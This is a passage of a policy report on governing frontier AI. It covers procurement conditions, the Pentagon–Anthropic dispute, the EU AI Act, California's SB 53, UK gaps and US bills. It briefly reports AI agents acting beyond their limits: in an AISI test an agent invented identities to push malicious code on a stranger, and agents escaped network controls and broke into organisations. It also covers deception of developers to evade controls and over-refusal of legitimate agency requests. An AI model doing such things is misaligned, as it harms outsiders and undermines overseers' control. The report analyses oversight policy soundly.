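| November 2020 | Suppliers must submit a score for their own compliance | Mostly the supplier |
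| November 2025 | CMMC terms begin to appear in new contracts | Mostly the supplier |
| November 2026 | Scheduled start of the phase that requires outside certification more widely | An authorised assessor |

The 2019 audit found that suppliers had not consistently implemented the requirements, including basic ones such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. The department's contracting offices had not checked suppliers' networks before awarding contracts.

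A company's own score can be far from the truth. In January 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the real figure was −142, but it didn't correct the record until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. In similar settlements, Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022, and Raytheon and a related company paid $8.4 million in 2025. Employees started all three cases, and without them the government might never have known. The penalties are small for a large contractor.

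The department estimated that an outside assessment for certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, on top of the cost of the security measures, and that more than 76,000 companies would need one. Training and authorising enough assessors was a big part of the work, and in January 2025 the inspector general found that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorising them. On the official schedule, the wider phase of outside certification begins almost nine years after the original deadline.

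#### Which lessons carry over to AI

The clearest lesson is that a government should expect inflated claims if nobody checks them. It should also begin training assessors before the requirement takes effect. Because audits are expensive, CSET recommends matching the strength of the check to the risk of the system. It also recommends leaving final approval with the government, even when private auditors do most of the work. The settlements suggest that governments should also protect employees who report false statements.

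Other parts of the cybersecurity experience don't transfer well to AI. A three-year certificate is reasonable for password rules, which change little in that time, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. CMMC assessors still check companies against the 2020 revision of SP 800-171, and an AI test that old would be of little use.

Frontier AI also has far fewer suppliers than defence. The Defense Department needed private assessors because it could not inspect tens of thousands of companies itself, whereas a government could test the products of a handful of frontier developers directly. But the department could impose a costly requirement and expect most suppliers to stay, because many defence contractors, unlike the leading AI developers, would go out of business without the Pentagon.

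Even so, CMMC had a limited effect on the rest of a company's work. It covers the systems that handle or protect the sensitive information, so a contractor can put that information on a small separate network and leave its other computers unchanged.

### What contract terms cannot reach

A developer that never sells to the government has no contract binding it to procurement requirements. Such developers include foreign companies that agencies avoid, start-ups that sell only to consumers, and any company that decides the terms aren't worth the money.

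Purchasing also comes too late to cover what a developer does with a model before selling it. A contract could require a supplier to control its internal use of models across the company, and some suppliers might agree. But that duty would normally end with the contract, and a developer with an unusually capable internal model might be the least willing to renew.

Open-weight models are the hardest to influence through procurement. An agency can set conditions for a contractor that runs one, as the GSA clause does, or refuse to use the model. Neither step affects people who download the weights elsewhere. The developer has no way of seeing how those people misuse the model, so the agency can't ask it to report that misuse.

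### OpenAI's purchase condition

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, would make safety evaluation a condition of government use. Agencies would ban frontier systems from government-owned devices unless the systems had undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". They would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models in "sensitive government contexts". Evaluators would test each system as deployed, with its safeguards, not just the model.

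Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI proposes that the US centre at NIST evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The purchase condition is stronger in that a developer would lose sales by skipping the evaluation. But as written, it requires only that an evaluation has taken place, so a model could perform terribly and remain eligible.

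The most detailed criticism comes from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) calls the condition reasonable at face value. She considers it one of the more enforceable parts of the blueprint because the government controls its own purchasing and needs no new authority. But she objects that it relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. If only a few companies can get a recognised evaluation, the government could end up buying from a short list of established developers. OpenAI would probably be on that list because it already has a testing agreement with the centre.

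Khan is right about the assessors, and right that nobody has an agreed measure of loss of control or of AI systems improving themselves. The objection is less convincing for hacking and biological misuse, which government testers already evaluate. The government could start with those subjects and add others as methods improve. It could also do the testing itself, an option Khan thinks may be faster and more independent with only about five frontier developers to cover. The condition might then read as follows, with illustrative figures:

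> An agency may buy or renew a product that relies on a frontier model, for any use on the published list of sensitive uses, only if the national AI safety body has tested the product with the agency's settings and the results meet the published pass marks. The body shall complete the test within 60 days of a developer's request, whatever the developer's size. If the body misses this deadline, the agency may try the product without live government data until the results arrive.

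This version adds the missing pass mark and gives small developers a way to qualify. If a test ran late, the sale would be delayed, but the product would not be approved by default, nor would its developer be excluded entirely. But testers would examine the product as the agency uses it, so a developer could still meet the condition by making a separate version for the government and leaving the product unchanged for other customers.

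### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

All of this assumes that the buyer wants safer AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic preceded GSA's first draft. It began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, after the two sides failed to agree, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

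The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight wars, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. In a March memo, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. Michael also said the company's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

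Anthropic said its limits reflected what Claude could safely do. It considered the model too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons, and argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

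The courts have disagreed. In August the California court ruled that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree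 to the rehearing.

The two rulings disagree less about the technology than they seem to. A company that can't alter a deployed model could still train new limits into the next one, and the department's tests might miss them. But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Neither side's commercial power settled the dispute. Anthropic kept its two limits despite the losses, but one supplier's restrictions can do little to limit a customer that can buy elsewhere. By September, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

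The department also wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. Biddle obtained a contract document that specified a model with "minimal refusal rates" and reported on it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase.

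An agency can fairly ask for a model that refuses fewer requests related to its work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But an agency shouldn't be the only judge of which safeguards are unnecessary, so a safety body outside the purchasing department should review any request to remove them. This review wouldn't settle which military and surveillance uses to permit. A contract is a poor place to decide that, because the two parties can negotiate in private and the next supplier may accept different terms.

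## How requirements differ from binding regulation, and how they become law

A law can bind a developer that has signed no agreement and sells nothing to the government. However, a law takes longer to make than other kinds of requirement, and mistakes in it are harder to correct. In the table, "regulation" covers both statutes and the detailed rules that agencies make under them.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who approves the text | What a breach leads to | How to challenge it | How fast it can change |
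| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline | Nobody | The agency that publishes it | Nothing directly, though a court may later consider it | Comments to the agency; courts rarely review advice | Weeks to months |
| Voluntary agreement | The signatories, but only morally | The signatories | Embarrassment, and possibly legal action over false statements | Refuse to sign, or withdraw | As soon as the signatories agree |
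| Technical standard | Those who claim to follow it | The members of a standards body | Loss of the claim or certificate | Objections and votes within the body | Usually one to three years |
| Contract term | The supplier that signs | The buyer and the supplier | Suspension, lost payment, damages or termination | A protest before the award, a contract claim after it | At the next order, or sooner if both sides agree |
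| Regulation | Everyone within its scope | A legislature, or an agency it has empowered | Orders, fines or removal from the market | Appeals and court review | Usually years; sometimes weeks for an emergency rule |

A company can ignore a guideline it dislikes, so nobody needs to argue about the wording. Once officials can fine the company, it has a right to know the reasons for a fine and to appeal, and its lawyers could spend two years in court disputing a phrase such as "highly capable".

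### Routes into law

Legislators rarely write test methods. They usually take a text that somebody else has written and attach a legal consequence to it.

The most direct way for a requirement to become law is for a statute to cite the document that contains it. The drafter then has to decide whether the citation covers only the current edition or later ones too. US federal rules generally have to name a particular edition, so an agency must amend its rule to adopt a newer one. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, by contrast, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the most recent version of NIST's risk profile for generative AI. This keeps the law up to date, but it also means that federal staff change Texas law whenever they revise a profile they meant as voluntary advice.

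A presumption of compliance leaves the company more choice. The statute sets a broad duty, and the authorities treat a company that follows an approved standard as having met that duty unless they can show otherwise. A company may use a different method, but it has to prove that the method works. The EU has regulated products such as toys this way since the 1980s. This approach gives small companies definite instructions while still letting large ones innovate. The risk is that companies following an outdated standard are still presumed to comply until someone withdraws it.

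Courts can use a guideline without new legislation. In a negligence case, the judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published advice is evidence of what a careful company would have done. If an agent damaged a stranger's systems, the victim's lawyer could point out that three federal agencies had recommended a network allowlist and ask why the developer had none. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios. But a court can act only after somebody has suffered harm, found out who caused it and paid for a lawsuit.

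Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it acts, and the regulator can make a requirement a condition of that permission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guides are advisory, for example, but if a power company promises in its application to follow one, that promise may become part of its licence. Licensing also puts the burden of official delay on the developer, which cannot release even a harmless model until the authority decides. Without licensing, a developer can release its model untested if officials are slow.

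A supervisor can adopt guidance as a basis for inspections. In November 2026 the US regulator of national banks gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The framework's 16 components include permitted uses, human oversight, testing and suppliers. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

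The framework creates no new legal duties, and under a 2021 rule examiners can't penalise a bank merely for departing from guidance. But a bank that expects examiners to ask about its AI agents will want good answers, and will probably put the same questions to the company that supplies its AI, so bank supervision could also affect AI developers.

### The EU's Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act states the duties of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk in a few lines. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties.

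The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere contributed, and the experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Act's deadline for the Code was 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. Companies that didn't sign still have to obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

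Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are not presumed to comply with the AI Act, which reserves that presumption for those that follow formal European standards. Until those standards exist, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it. Officials can update the Code without amending the Act.

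The Code's precision varies widely. Measure 5.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), commits signatories to "appropriate" mitigations throughout a model's life to keep systemic risks "acceptable". Each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a binding duty still depends on a limit the developer has chosen. The rules for reporting incidents are much more specific and set deadlines that an assessor can check. A signatory has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

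#### The first enforcement

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. AISI, which has no enforcement powers, has about three times as many technical specialists.

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were harder to answer than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer. A small unit can therefore make companies assemble evidence that would take the unit months to collect itself, though someone still has to read the responses.

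In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the incidents at AI companies as the first test of enforcement. Enforcing the Act in these cases is difficult because it mainly covers models that a provider has put on the EU market. One of its recitals, which explain how to interpret the Act, excludes a company's own model while the company uses it for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a safety test is such a process. The Commission could reply that the exclusion stops applying once an agent breaks into somebody else's systems, and its argument would be stronger. But it could only make that argument after the break-in, and it has a weaker basis under the Act for setting conditions on the test beforehand.

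### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. If a developer changes its framework substantially, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

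Developers decide what to promise in their frameworks, and the state makes those promises enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague.

The penalty is also small for the companies it covers. Anthropic was earning $14 billion a year in February 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about 40 minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $420 million. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a finding that a company had broken state law might worry its customers more than the fine would.

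#### Carnegie's study of implementation

The fullest study so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies say.

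The study finds that much depends on decisions California is making now, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also finds that the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess developers, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces its successors. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a poor choice in California may spread.

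The wording of California's SB 53 shows why governments may not learn about some serious AI incidents. As passed in 2025, the law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if the model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In AISI's July tests, an agent invented identities to push malicious code on a stranger. This is the kind of incident that has most alarmed governments this year, but it would probably not qualify under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer.

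Ziosi and the other writers include people who know the system well. One now works at the emergency office that receives the reports. Another has joined Anthropic, which has to comply with the law, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI. This makes their advice on what companies can practically do valuable, but California should ask others how much to trust the companies.

#### California's next steps

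California was already preparing to go further. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie study. Under them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

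These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to create the main powers. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom plans an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster once they pass. This is sensible because an agency can recruit evaluators and design a reporting form before it has the power to require anyone to complete it.

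### The ten gaps in Britain's voluntary system

Britain has no equivalent of either law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and argued that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified and compares what existing tools can do about each one with what a law could add.

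| Gap | What advice, promises or contracts can do | What a law could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No definition of harms and acceptable risks | Each developer sets its own limits | One set of limits for everyone |
| 2. No statutory powers for model access | Developers grant access and can withdraw it | A penalty for refusing |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Large customers can insist on an audit | Audits of developers whose customers don't ask |
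| 4. Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | AISI can publish good practice | Duties that apply before there is a product to buy |
| 5. No safety evidence required before release | A department can demand evidence before it buys | Evidence before anyone can use the model |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | A contract can cover the product a department uses | Reports from every developer, including on failed tests |
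| 7. No power to stop deployment | A department can stop using a product | An order that stops everyone's use |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Officials can advise against publishing weights | A check before publication |
| 9. Poor liability and redress | The parties to a contract can agree compensation | A clearer claim for strangers whom an agent harms |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | A company can promise not to retaliate | A remedy for an employee if it does |

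Contracts help with about half of the gaps, but only for the customer that signs. They don't help someone whose computer an agent attacks during a test, because that person has no contract with anyone involved. Timing matters most for the eighth gap, because a court order can't recall model weights once they are published.

The committee doesn't think one statute would be enough, so it proposes five approaches that work together: targeted legislation on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. Another parliamentary committee, on human rights, had called for a law in September. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the human rights committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain.

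The British government would rather start with an international agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

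This order is practical because, as the committee notes, companies based in the US and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's legal reach. Britain could still regulate companies that sell there, but a developer might respond by delaying its British release. Developers would find it harder to avoid rules that several countries adopted together.

An international principle such as "humans must keep control" contains no test, deadline or penalty, and it binds a company only when a country puts it into domestic law. Britain could draft that law while it negotiates. It could also more easily persuade other governments to require incident reports if British developers already had to file them.

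### Proposals in the United States

Federal proposals have become much more specific since the summer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that Senator Cantwell set out six principles in October, including mandatory standards and continuous independent testing.

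By early December Congress had three detailed proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | What developers would have to meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies, before internal or external use | Safety standards set by government, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow |
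| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it would let the US centre at NIST require meaningful human oversight of AI research and so, in effect, ban its full automation. They mainly criticise the delay of 18 months before most of its measures would start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Developers have replaced their leading models several times in less time than that. A better timetable would introduce incident reporting and model access within a few months and keep the longer delay for standards that have not yet been written.

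None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) argues that this is a mistake because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. He has a point about forms and definitions, since reporting the same incident in three formats doesn't improve safety. But that doesn't mean Congress should cancel state duties before replacing them. A federal law could set one reporting format and still let states require more protection.

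Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues also report that the task force behind the voluntary White House Accord has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Accord had no timetable when the companies signed it, so the deadline makes at least one promise easier to check.

#### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy paper, borrows from the controls on nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

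Two developers can currently give similar models different risk ratings and apply different safeguards, a problem that a shared scale would solve. But setting hazard levels for models is harder than the nuclear comparison suggests. The Energy Department classifies a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. A model's hazard level would depend on how hard evaluators had tried to draw out its abilities, and it could rise when somebody gave the model better tools. Six months might be enough to set the cyber levels, where tests are relatively mature, but a scale for loss of control would have to rest on much weaker evidence.

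The biosafety comparison is closer, and it shows how guidance can become binding. The four US biosafety levels come from an advisory manual. Research funders require grant recipients to follow it, and federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens direct laboratories to consider it when they write their safety plans. An AI hazard scale could also start as guidance, before Congress agrees on a statute.

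The paper would also place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, as regulators already do at nuclear plants and large banks. Examiners could see training and internal use while there was still time to change them. They would review only national security matters, not business decisions or content moderation. Examiners who spend years in one company may adopt its point of view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at a plant, and an AI law would need a similar rule.

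A third part of the proposal covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Developers would have to disclose known risks and could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious ones, recklessly disregarded warnings or misrepresented what a system could do. The paper argues that legal protections written for conventional weapons can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated.

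#### What developers propose

Amodei has suggested five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, so requiring them would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that has none.

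Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes that governments use industry's expertise but keep authority over the requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the AI systems they control. It also asks governments to agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

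Support from three large developers is good evidence that large developers can bear such duties, but much weaker evidence that the duties would be strict enough or that a company with 50 employees could afford them.

### Whether to make binding rules now

Competition is one of the best reasons for acting early. A developer that spends three extra months on safety testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a cautious company has a reason to hurry. A binding rule imposes the same delay on both. Voluntary agreements can't do this reliably, because the company most willing to take risks is also the most likely to stay out.

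Legislation is also slow, so a government that waits for conclusive evidence before legislating faces a further delay before the law takes effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as next summer. If those forecasts are roughly right, a statute that takes effect in 2028 would come too late for the period it was meant to cover. The paper argues that American states may be able to act faster than Congress.

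The history of the AI Act also supports the case for patience. The 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models because few legislators were thinking about them, and negotiators added those duties only after ChatGPT appeared. A law written around the technology of 2021 would have missed the most important systems of 2026. But negotiators could add the duties fairly quickly because a bill was already in progress.

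British ministers and officials have made a similar argument for caution. A government witness told the UK Parliament that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where the technology is going, and pointed to the expertise the government had built up in AISI. In a June debate in the House of Lords, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker described British fears of impeding growth and said that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe. The speaker still thought regulation and growth were compatible, and asked why ministers would legislate on cybersecurity but not on AI safety.

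The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) advised the government not to rush the bill it was then drafting to make companies' voluntary commitments binding. It argued that restrictive rules were unjustified because the systems of the day posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks. That case for waiting was reasonable in September 2024, but it would be hard to make today, after agents have broken into real organisations. The paper's advice on how to legislate has lasted better. It recommended that the statute set out the purpose and powers, and that expert bodies decide thresholds, test methods and reporting formats.

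Immature science is a fair objection to a pass mark for monitorability, but not to duties to report incidents, grant access for testing or restrict an agent's network connection. Reporting and access would also produce the evidence that advocates of waiting say is missing. Governments could therefore make those duties binding now and wait to set numerical limits until tests can support them.

The network allowlist from AISI's July incident could become law in this form. The wording is illustrative:

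> (1) An operator shall take reasonable steps to prevent an AI agent under test from acting against anyone who has not agreed to take part.
>
> (2) The regulator shall publish a code on network access, on the advice of the national AI safety body, and review it at least every 24 months.
>
> (3) The regulator shall presume that an operator who follows the current code has taken reasonable steps to control network access, unless the operator knew the agent could bypass the controls.
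>
> (4) The regulator may order an operator to suspend a test for up to 14 days if it has reason to believe the test endangers outsiders. The operator may appeal to a court, but shall obey the order in the meantime.

The allowlist and its connection test are in the code, so officials can update them without amending subsection (1). An operator with a better design may use it and defend it as reasonable. The exception in subsection (3) prevents a company from relying on an outdated code when its own staff have already seen an agent escape.

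### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The clause lets the safety body advise but leaves issuing orders to others. The Tony Blair Institute recommended this separation for AISI. It wanted Parliament to establish AISI as an independent technical body, but thought regulatory powers would threaten AISI's position as a trusted one. Companies are likely to be more open with testers who can't fine them. OpenAI shared prototypes of its safeguards with AISI in 2025, and might not have done so if it had expected a penalty.

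Separating testing from regulation also protects the quality of the decision, because an agency that has designed a test, run it and announced a danger will find it awkward to admit that the test was faulty. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them. The board can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the airline.

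The main argument for having one body both evaluate models and enforce the rules is that too few people can evaluate a frontier model. A regulator without any of them would have to take the word of either the developer or the tester. Passing findings between two organisations also takes time, which matters if a dangerous model is days from release. The EU has put evaluation and enforcement in the same office, though it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Bank examiners both inspect and enforce, and banks still talk to them because they have to. AISI's dependence on goodwill did not protect its access in the autumn.

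On balance, the tester should have a legal right of access and a duty to report what it finds, and a separate official should decide whether to stop a model. This keeps most of the trust without leaving access to the developer's discretion. SAFE comes fairly close, since the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a release, but the centre that tests models would also set some of the limits they have to meet. The regulator would need a few technical staff of its own to question the tester's report.

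A bigger conflict arises when one body has to both promote an industry and regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1975, and Congress abolished it largely for that reason. CAISI has a milder version of this conflict, because it must test American companies' models and also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of those companies. Giving it regulatory powers without removing the second task would make the conflict much worse.

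Separating the tester from the regulator also does not protect it from politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI staff were answering informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The Tony Blair Institute wrote that Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost effectiveness because it never became independent as planned. A statute can make interference harder by giving the tester's director a fixed term, guaranteeing the tester's budget for several years, and requiring the tester to publish its findings by a set date unless a named minister gives written reasons for withholding them.
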